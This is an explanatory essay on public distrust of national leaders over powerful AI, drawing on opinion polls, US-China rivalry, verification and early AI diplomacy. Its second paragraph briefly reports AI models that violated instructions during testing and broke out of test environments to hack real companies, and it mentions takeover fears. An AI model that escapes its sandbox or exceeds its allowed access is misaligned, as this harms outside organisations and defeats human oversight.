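# Public distrust of national leaders over powerful AI, and what the history of arms control says about it

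## What people doubt, and the terms needed to discuss it

Public distrust of national leaders over powerful AI is the belief, common in many countries, that presidents, party leaders and legislators will not govern the technology responsibly. The distrust concerns decisions these leaders can make, such as whether to slow AI companies down or urge them on, which countries may buy the chips that AI systems run on, and whether a weapon may attack without a human's approval.

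Whether to trust leaders with powerful AI became a pressing question in 2026. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of AI models that violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broke out of the test environment and hacked into real companies. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that building AI far smarter than humans with current methods would end in catastrophe, told the broadcaster that the median researcher in a survey by AI Impacts gave about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers the fear of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. A person can distrust leaders over AI without taking a side in that dispute, because some reasons for distrust have nothing to do with catastrophe.

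### Four doubts

Pollsters and commentators tend to use the word "distrust" for four separate doubts. Leaders may not understand AI. They may understand it well enough but not take its risks seriously. They may want it for their own power. Or they may mean well but refuse to hold back because a rival state would gain if they did.

The plainest example of leaders seeming not to understand AI comes from the US Congress. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told them they never or rarely use AI. Roger Wicker, who is 75 and chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". The count covers only politicians who talked to the reporters, so it doesn't show how common this is in Congress as a whole, and not using a chatbot is weak evidence of not understanding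 AI. Senator Tim Kaine replied that he reads a lot about the subject, and Representative Frank Pallone that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. Combs (2026), in *The most overrated AI question asked of politicians*, likewise thinks that voters need not expect elected officials to be AI experts. Senators also have an excuse, because they are allowed to use only the most basic AI tools, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026).

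Congressional staffing seems more worrying than whether legislators use AI themselves. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes offices with little technical knowledge, where briefings sponsored by AI companies fill the gap. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, says aides come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". A legislator who has never opened a chatbot but has good independent advisers could well write a better law than a daily user who hears mainly from lobbyists.

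President Donald Trump's statements illustrate the doubt about seriousness. In September 2026 he dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy", CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported. Two months later he told a summit in China that AI is "almost completely good" but has "some bad elements", and that "we have to be careful", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). These statements alone are not enough to establish what he believes. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said in September that American officials do think AI is risky, but that when they look at China their first concern is technological competition. If she is right, some of what the public takes for indifference to the risk is concern about competing with China.

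The suspicion that leaders would use AI for their own power is harder to tie to a specific case. LeCun expressed it in general terms when he told TVW that the "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger, because AI will mediate what people read and learn. In China, the head of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security in the hands of people "with ulterior motives", according to Associated Press' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* summarises the view of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Beijing worries less about human extinction than about AI helping to start a mass movement that could topple the Communist Party. A government with that worry has a reason to control AI to stay in power, but this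 doesn't show that it has done so, and Chen presented his concern as one of national security.

Rivalry between countries gives people a reason to doubt even well-meaning leaders. When Democratic lawmakers asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards, he answered that if the United States rushed regulation into law, it "will lose the race to China". In the same CBS News report, Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other. Stephanie Stewart, a schoolteacher in Utah, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) that she cannot see why the country has to settle for "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

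Johnson would not accept that his position is irresponsible, and many people agree with him at least in part. In his view, a leader who lets China get ahead has failed at the first duty of the office. Representative Kat Cammack argues that Beijing would be "perfectly happy" to watch Americans frighten themselves into slowing down. Wang says the Chinese government sees calls for a slower pace as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans want AI development to slow down and also think their country must develop it faster than China.

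The remedy depends on which doubt a person holds. Better advisers would help leaders who do not understand the technology, and scientists and voters can press leaders who understand it but are unconcerned. Neither advice nor pressure would stop a leader who wants AI as a tool for ruling, and giving such a leader the power to license every AI system might make matters worse. The usual protections against such a leader are courts, an independent legislature and a free press. If the doubt is about rivalry between countries, the remedy also requires something from the other country, or at least a convincing argument that one's own country can safely hold back alone.

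Survey questions rarely separate these doubts. In May, CBS News (2026) asked Americans whether government policy would make sure that people use AI in appropriate ways, and about two-thirds said it would not. Someone could give that answer because Congress seems ignorant, because the president seems careless or power-hungry, or because of China. They could also just dislike the party in power, which has little to do with AI.

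### Trust in persons, institutions and agreements

What people trust also varies. It may be a particular leader, an institution such as a legislature or a regulator, or an agreement between states.

Trust in a person rests on their character and past behaviour. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) measures this kind of trust in company heads. Trump invited the same kind of trust on 20 November 2026, when he told reporters that he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or how they would apply. Anyone reassured by the announcement was relying on the word of two men, either of whom could change his mind or leave office.

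Institutions outlast their members and have staff, written procedures and, in some countries, courts that can overrule them, so a citizen can think poorly of a president and still expect the regulator to do its work. Voters do distinguish between leaders and institutions. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, about twice as many chose Congress as chose the president. Other poll questions don't separate the two. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* reports that the Pew Research Center asked people around the world how much they trust the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI. A respondent in Kenya or Germany who hears "the United States" may be thinking of Trump, of federal agencies or of the country in general.

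An agreement is a set of promises that each side must keep only if the other does. To rely on it, a government needs a text precise enough for both sides to tell a breach from compliance, a way to detect a breach, and a way to respond. The parties detect breaches through verification, which means checking on one another with, for instance, inspectors, satellites or counts of declared equipment. Verification is meant to let a government rely on the agreement without having to trust the other side's leader. Two governments that think each other dishonest can still sign a limit if each expects to catch the other cheating in time to react.

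David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, denies that this can work with China. He said in September that nobody could verify whether China honoured a commitment on AI, and he contrasted this with the nuclear tensions of the Cold War: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His argument depends mostly on the claim that verification is impossible, since American and Soviet leaders did not trust each other either. If checking were possible for AI, the lack of trust would be a reason to insist on checks rather than to refuse an agreement.

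Even good verification requires some trust. Somebody has to believe the inspectors, and each government has to expect its own officials to act on bad news. An agreement between states also does little to show whether each government controls its own companies, which build most of the AI. Before a summit in September, a social media account with links to Chinese state media argued that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules work on its own AI companies. Citizens get even less assurance about their own leaders. A treaty that lets the United States and China check each other does nothing to stop an American president or Xi from misusing AI against their own citizens.

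### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later, so a law or treaty that limits "frontier AI" has to specify how to recognise it.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in most tasks. It is still hypothetical, although some people who build AI expect it soon. Since autumn 2026 the word has also been used to mean AI in general, which causes confusion. Trump proposed the new name to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal, as the Hungarian news site Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) recalled. His officials adopted the term, often shortening it to SI. When Trump said in November that the United States would oppose anything "to control or stifle SI", as quoted in ABP Live's *APEC Summit*, he meant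 the whole industry, including chatbots. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote the same month that "superintelligence is arriving", he meant the hypothetical kind, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain to its readers.

Compute is the specialised chips and processing power that companies need to train and run AI systems. Governments already fight over it. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports allegations by American officials and lawmakers that the restrictions are being evaded by smuggling chips and by renting chips in third countries.

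A dual-use technology, such as AI that finds flaws in software, has both civilian and military uses. In September, American researchers used AI to expose a weakness in WeChat, the Chinese app that more than 800 million people use. An app's owner can repair a flaw once someone reports it, but a hostile intelligence service with the same tool could keep the flaw secret and use it to break in. Limits are hard to write because a ban on the dangerous use may also prevent the useful one.

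Restraint is a state's choice not to build, test or use something that it could. A state can choose it alone or by agreement, and can limit use without limiting development. After Trump met Xi in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a restraint on use, under which AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. Export controls are not restraint in this sense, because they limit a rival rather than the state that imposes them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", which needs no treaty because each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does.

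An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side responds to what the other is doing, or to what it believes the other is doing. Politicians often use "race" for AI, but whether the word fits is debatable, and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) discusses the two countries' different strategies. American companies are trying to build the most capable systems with the best chips, while China is seeking wide adoption of cheaper models that anyone can download and adapt. Companies in both countries would also want customers and profits even without competition from the other country. To the extent that profit drives the build-up, an agreement between governments would remove only part of the pressure to build.

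### Who decides

In the United States, the president, Congress and a handful of companies share the decisions about AI. The president can act quickly. Trump has signed executive orders to limit regulation by the states, and he has a say over which chips China may buy. Congress writes national law, but much of the legislative activity is in the states, where Transformer counts 1,346 AI bills before 48 legislatures this year. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, decide what to build and when to release it. American intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, but under a voluntary arrangement. Senator Bernie Sanders, in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, complains that "a handful of the richest people in the world" have made virtually all the decisions while Congress was "asleep at the wheel". Private firms also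 build the leading models in China, but with more state money and industrial planning.

The United States and China dominate the discussion because they build most of the powerful AI systems. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese institutions 35, according to Stanford University's AI Index figures reported in Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* (2026), and by March 2026 the measured performance gap between the best American and best Chinese models was 2.7%. The United States keeps a large lead in chips and private investment. A limit on only one of the two countries would let the other continue close to the frontier, so arguments about American restraint quickly turn to what China would do. Other countries have a stake in the outcome but much less control over it.

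### What each kind of evidence can test

Polls cannot show whether people are right about their leaders, and a large majority may be too cynical or too generous. Leaders' actions on AI are better evidence of whether they understand it, take its risks seriously or seek to exploit it, although the record is short and public statements are a poor guide to motives.

The doubt about rivalry requires different evidence. Theory can identify the conditions under which two well-meaning governments would fail to hold back, but it doesn't establish that the United States and China meet those conditions. History shows whether rivals have ever limited weapons they wanted, how they checked on each other and how long the limits lasted. Most of that history concerns missiles, warheads and test explosions, and software may be harder to count. Technical studies address that difficulty. Sacks's claim that nobody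 could verify a Chinese promise is partly about chips, data centres and what an inspector could learn from them, and engineers can test that part without knowing Xi's intentions.

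## What opinion polls find about trust in governments on AI

The widest survey of public trust in governments on AI comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that takes no policy positions. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results from 25 countries. Between 8 January and 26 April 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and through an online panel in Australia. In the last week of March, 3,605 members of a standing panel in the United States answered the questions about trust.

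The organisation recruits its American panel by drawing home addresses at random, but few of the people it approaches answer. In a June 2025 wave, the response rate over all stages of recruitment was 3%. Pollsters correct for this by weighting the answers so the sample matches the population on age, education, party and other traits. Weighting can't fully make up for people who refuse surveys because they distrust institutions, so polls of Americans may understate distrust somewhat.

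Each respondent said how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure. In the median country, the one in the middle of a ranking of all 25, 55% had at least some trust in their own country and 32% had little or none. The medians for the EU were 53% and 34%, for the United States 37% and 48%, and for China 27% and 60%. A median gives Hungary the same weight as India, so these figures are not shares of the world's population.

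Trust varied widely between countries. In India, 89% trusted their own country, including 71% who had a lot of trust in it. In Greece, 22% trusted their own country, and the share was also low in Argentina (33%), Brazil (36%) and Italy (37%). Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting the United States and 47% not. In 19 of the other 24 countries, more than 44% trusted their own country.

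Doubts about one's own country don't always extend to others. Only 46% of Nigerians trusted Nigeria to regulate AI, but 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China. In France, by contrast, 47% trusted their own country and 47% trusted the EU, but only 21% trusted the United States and 17% trusted China.

### What goes with trust

People who like a country tend to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to do so, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Poushter and colleagues found a similar gap in every country surveyed outside the United States, and a similar gap in trust in China in all 25 countries surveyed. Few respondents can have studied how the United States or China regulates AI, so many probably answered from their general impression of the country.

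In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were also more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI effectively. In the United States, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats (both figures include independents who lean towards the party). In Germany, 43% of supporters of the Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. Trust in a foreign country can divide people by their politics just as much. Among Australians, 53% of those on the political right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% of those on the left.

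In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited trusted their country to do this, compared with 16% of the concerned. It was narrower in Indonesia (81% and 69%). The same pattern appears in views of foreign powers. In Mexico, 56% of people who were mainly excited trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 32% of those mainly concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*.

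Two explanations would fit. People who trust their regulators may feel free to enjoy the technology, or people who enjoy it may see little that needs regulating and so easily believe that the government can cope. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show which is right. Under either explanation, rising alarm about AI and falling trust in governments would tend to appear together, so a poll that found both would not show that governments had started doing a worse job.

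### What high trust in India and China means

India's 89% is weak evidence of support for Indian AI policy, because many respondents had heard little or nothing about AI. In the same survey, only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, while 32% had heard or read a little, 35% had heard nothing and 19% gave no answer. So at least 43% of Indian adults trusted their country to regulate AI but had either heard nothing about it or gave no answer when asked. Their trust is better evidence of confidence in India or its government than of their views on AI. The survey also interviewed Indians face to face, and some people may hesitate to criticise their own country to a stranger.

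People who had heard more about AI often had more trust in foreign powers to regulate it, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), which covers 13,696 adults in 12 countries and territories, surveyed between 8 February and 13 May 2026. In Sri Lanka, 76% of those who had heard a lot about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 44% of the rest. Part of the reason is that people who know less are more likely to say they are unsure.

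In the 2026 survey, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. In 2025, the EU had come first and China last. The two surveys have no country in common, so they don't show that China overtook the others within a year. The 12 places surveyed in 2026 are mostly middle-income countries, where people tend to view China more favourably than in rich ones. China was the clear favourite in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The Philippines was the only place where people trusted the United States more than both China and the EU.

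Some real shift in trust towards China is still plausible. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner, 2026) reports that opinions of China have recently improved while opinions of the United States have worsened. Trust on AI follows such opinions closely. But *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, in which most saw China ahead of the United States in AI capability, though China still trailed on trust. Which of the two is trusted more probably depends a good deal on which countries the pollster chooses.

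China was not one of the 25 countries surveyed in 2025 or the 12 in 2026, so these figures measure foreigners' trust in China, not whether Chinese people trust their own leaders. The word "effectively" also limits what the figures show. A Kenyan or Malaysian who thinks the Chinese state can make its companies obey has good reason to answer that China regulates AI effectively, but may still doubt that Beijing would hold back a weapon, or hold back at all if the United States went ahead.

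### American doubts in 2026

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI more often than they have asked anyone else, and in 2026 the answers about government were mostly unfavourable. In a Pew Research Center survey from 17 to 23 February, 67% of American adults had not too much or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", up from 62% in 2024 (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026).

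The parties switched places during this five-point rise. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By 2026 the Republican share had fallen to 61% and the Democratic share had risen to 74%. The obvious explanation is that Joe Biden was president during the earlier survey and Trump during the later one. That does not explain all of the distrust, since about six in ten Republicans still lacked confidence in a government that their own party led.

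The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of US adult citizens thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, while 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% too much. The survey covered 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Majorities in both parties chose "too little" (77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans). Among the small group who expect AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% also chose it, which suggests that people can like the technology and still want it regulated.

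Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used the same yes-or-no question in April 2025 and March 2026, on whether the government is "doing enough to regulate the use of AI". The share who thought it was not rose from 69% to 74%, while the share who thought it was fell slightly, from 15% to 13%. On a related question, the share who believed that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose more, from 37% to 47%, mostly because fewer people answered that they didn't know enough to judge.

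Only one of the polls comes close to measuring doubt about whether leaders take AI seriously. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos questioned 4,506 adults online, including 3,526 registered voters, over six days ending on 5 October. The poll had a margin of error of two points. CNA reported in October 2026 that 57% of the registered voters thought the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. A third of Republicans agreed about the administration. The gap of only three points suggests that many voters fault the federal government as a whole.

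Voters who are unhappy with Trump on AI have not turned to the Democrats. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, conducted from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the survey, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said they could trust neither. The Los Angeles Times adds that even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own was better equipped, and roughly three in ten trusted neither.

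Some pollsters have political aims, so their results need to be checked against other polls. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messages, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. Majorities of both Democrats (74%) and Republicans (61%) want more. Other polls support these figures. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80% of Democratic and 61% of Republican voters favoured stricter rules. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, who do not work for a political campaign, found that nearly the same overall share as in Navigator's poll were dissatisfied with how little the government had done. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reported a survey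 with the same general result.

### How the wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who are content with their government on AI has ranged from 13% to 44%, depending on the question. The gap is far too large to be sampling error, and events explain only part of it.

The best comparison is between two questions from the same organisation. In 2024, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government" to regulate AI effectively. In March 2025, 47% had little or no trust in "the United States" to do so. In February 2026, when the question again used the 2024 wording, the share was 67%. If all three numbers measured the same opinion, distrust fell by 15 points and then rose by 20, which is hard to believe. More likely, "the United States" makes people think of the country's companies, courts and universities, and stirs some patriotism, while "the U.S. government" makes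 them think of politicians and federal agencies. Respondents in 2025 also rated the United States alongside China and the EU, which may have made it look better to them.

Republicans' answers support this reading. In March 2025, 54% of them trusted the United States to regulate AI. Eleven months later, 61% lacked confidence in the US government to do it. Trump was president both times. A conservative can, without contradiction, believe in America and doubt that federal regulators do anything well, though some Republicans may also have become disappointed with Trump between the two polls.

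A forecast also differs from a judgment of the present. Someone who thinks the government is able to regulate AI but is not yet doing so would count as trusting in a question about ability and as dissatisfied in a question about whether the government is doing enough. Conversely, a libertarian who thinks regulators are incompetent may be glad that they have done so little.

The answer options also affect the results. In the Annenberg survey, a third of respondents chose either "about the right amount" or "too much". In a Quinnipiac question from the same few weeks, which offered only yes or no, 13% thought the government was doing enough. Another 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, which accounts for part of the difference. The rest may be people with no strong view who choose "about the right amount" as a safe middle answer when it is offered, and otherwise say the government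 isn't doing enough.

Polls that repeat the same question over time are more useful than any single figure. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, compares two Fox News polls in which the share of respondents confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026. Draeger takes this as evidence of growing doubt, but a three-point change is small and could be chance. If anything, the low confidence in 2023 is more striking, because few people had then used a chatbot for more than a few months and there was little record to judge.

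### Distrust over AI and distrust of government in general

Americans who distrust their government on AI may distrust it in general. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question about AI and about other areas, such as food safety or banking. If confidence were equally low in all of them, the distrust would not be specific to AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in each of eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better, a gap of 65 points. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. More people thought the two would have done about the same on AI (24%) than on any other area. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, calls the relative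 lack of polarisation "particularly striking". The difference is real but modest, since a gap of 65 points still means that most partisans judge AI policy by who is in charge.

Views of companies also changed along party lines. Pew Research Center found in both 2024 and 2026 that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The election changed the party in government but not the companies' management, so the change of president seems to have affected how people saw the whole field of AI.

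Partisanship doesn't explain all of the distrust. A third of Republicans fault a Republican administration for neglecting AI's risks, and about half of each party's supporters don't call their own party the better one on AI. These people may distrust politicians in general, like Stephanie Stewart, a Utah schoolteacher who told the Los Angeles Times that anyone in Washington is weak "on doing anything for anyone but themselves right now". Part of the distrust is partisan, part is a broader suspicion of politicians, and some of the rest probably concerns AI itself, but the existing poll questions don't allow a reliable estimate of each part's size.

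Distrust of politicians has not made Americans want to leave AI to the industry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3% had a lot. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) found that in November, 33% had confidence in tech leaders, the lowest share for any group in the survey. Navigator Research found that people would most trust independent experts from outside government and industry to regulate AI. Experts can advise or inspect, but only a government can make their rules binding on a company. This may be why so many Americans ask for more regulation from a government they don't expect to regulate well.

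### Slowing down and falling behind

Support for "more regulation" is a poor guide to what people think about restraint between states, because the phrase covers many different concerns. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 56% wanted limits on building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities in November's exit polls opposed data centres in their own community. A person who wants a quieter neighbourhood and a secure job can say that AI needs more regulation without having any view on superintelligence or China.

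Labow found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In the late September survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The same survey asked respondents to choose among four statements about what AI companies in the United States should do. 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

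Support drops when the question is about a pause, or about slowing down at the risk of falling behind another country. *Poll* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports a survey of 2,064 American adults that the research firm Public First conducted online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. It found that 48% supported a pause in AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. When respondents were grouped by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, 58% on the left favoured a pause and 28% opposed it, compared with 44% and 40% on the right. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Politico described its respondents as split on whether it is acceptable to slow down "and potentially fall behind".

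The difference between 86% and 48% is partly due to the measures themselves, not only to China. A safety standard is milder than a pause, and most people find it easy to favour standards for any product. Still, many Americans would welcome the drawback named in the Quinnipiac question, since most of them think AI is moving too fast. They do mind falling behind a rival, and according to Politico, that prospect has the strongest effect on Trump's voters.

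The same poll is the source of the much-repeated figure that 63% of Americans see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. That figure combines the 17% who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who see a significant risk and the 26% who see a moderate one. The largest of the three groups therefore holds the mildest view, and it is unclear what a "moderate" risk of human extinction means. The timing may also have raised the number. Shortly before the poll, past and present employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. But the fear is evidently not just a reaction to that news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll in October, 62% agreed that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025, long before those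 warnings.

If 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of destruction and only 48% want a pause, at least 15% see the risk but don't support pausing. Some may think that a pause would not work, or that the benefits are worth a moderate risk. Others may agree with Trump that a pause by one country would leave the danger in place and let a rival take the lead. In 2025, only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively and 76% did not, so many of those who fear AI most are bound to worry about China taking the lead.

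Many Americans think China already leads in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a survey between 22 and 28 June, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered the two about equal, and 33% were not sure. The usual measures put the United States ahead, since American institutions produce more of the notable models and their best ones are slightly better. People who mistakenly think China leads may want the United States to hurry to catch up, or may feel that it has less of a lead to lose by slowing down.

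The public gives competition with China a lower priority than safety. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. Respondents could have given all these aims the same high rating, which makes the lower figure for China more meaningful. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was behaving irresponsibly, told Reuters that competition with China is an important concern but "not top of mind for most Americans".

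Defenders of competition can fairly reply that nearly half the country is a large share. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to rate competing with China as very important, so a Republican president who talks constantly about China is representing his own voters. He could add that leading in AI serves other goals people value, such as a growing economy, which most adults also rated highly. The earlier CBS News poll, from May, found that most Americans wanted AI to slow down and also wanted their country to stay ahead of China. A leader can satisfy both wishes only if China slows down too.

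Public support for restraint in military uses of AI may be growing. In October, 57% of voters opposed letting the US government use AI to pick targets for military strikes, up from 49% in August 2025, according to Reuters/Ipsos polls reported by CNA. The question did not mention what other armies would do. Opposition might well be lower if voters were told that China or Russia was already choosing targets with AI, as the comparison between safety standards and a pause suggests.

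### Limits that bind a rival too

Most of these questions describe restraint by one country. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked what AI companies in the United States should do, and Politico's poll asked respondents to consider slowing down at the risk of falling behind. Under an agreement with China, both sides would have to slow down. A person who opposes an American pause because China would carry on might support a joint one, so the 48% figure for a pause could understate support for an agreement that both sides kept.

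Polls on American restraint could also overstate support for a deal, because some people who would accept restraint for its own sake may object to a deal with a government they consider dishonest. That objection should weaken if inspectors could catch cheating. To measure this, pollsters would have to describe the same limit to two similar groups, with inspections for one and without them for the other, and compare the answers. A question about trust in China to "regulate" AI is a poor substitute because it concerns how China treats its own companies, and a state can control its companies firmly while breaking its agreements with other countries.

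Only 5% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on relations between the United States and China in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the lowest share for any of the seven areas it covered. The question was about AI in general, and people who doubt that AI will improve relations could still want their leaders to negotiate. But the result suggests that a president who announced an agreement with China would have to persuade a sceptical public that it would work.

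Europeans would have doubts about both signatories. In 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that 33% of Germans trusted the United States to regulate AI and 23% trusted China. In Britain the figures were 37% and 24%. Far more people trusted the EU, 71% in Germany and 56% in Britain, although Britain is no longer a member. The EU can set rules for AI that companies sell in Europe, but it has far less say over what American and Chinese companies build at home.

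## What national leaders have done about AI so far

In the roughly three years since late 2023, heads of government have signed declarations on AI, opened talks, restricted chip sales and announced understandings with rivals. Hardly any of these steps require a state to give up something it could build.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The first broad international statement on frontier AI was the Bletchley Declaration, which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed on 1 November 2023 at a summit in Britain. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They promised to study the dangers together and to meet again, but did not agree to any limits on what they could build or any checks on one another.

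Governments at the Bletchley summit acknowledged the danger in writing, so they could not easily claim ignorance of it afterwards. As a result of the summit, Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test frontier models, and some 30 countries nominated experts to advise on an international scientific report about AI's risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report.

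American domestic policy on AI proved easy to reverse. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as his party's platform had promised voters. The platform said the order held back innovation. The reversal was still a warning to foreign governments about relying on an American president's word.

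Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower understanding in Peru on 16 November 2024, agreeing that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official summaries of the meeting. The promise required little change from the United States, because its published nuclear policy had required a human "in the loop" since 2022, and neither side could check the other. But it was the first time the leaders of the two countries had jointly ruled out a specific use of AI.

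In February 2025, about 60 governments, including China's and India's, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The Paris declaration dealt with catastrophic harm far less than the Bletchley one had, so China's signature and the American and British refusals are all weak evidence of how much those governments care about such harm. Vance's speech is a better guide to American policy than the missing signature, because he said the administration wanted to build faster.

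### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Trump visited Beijing two years later. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI.

China and the United States gave different reasons for their talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was taking the lead in AI. American officials spoke of shared risks. Both accounts could be true, since a government that fears losing its lead has more reason to want limits on its rival.

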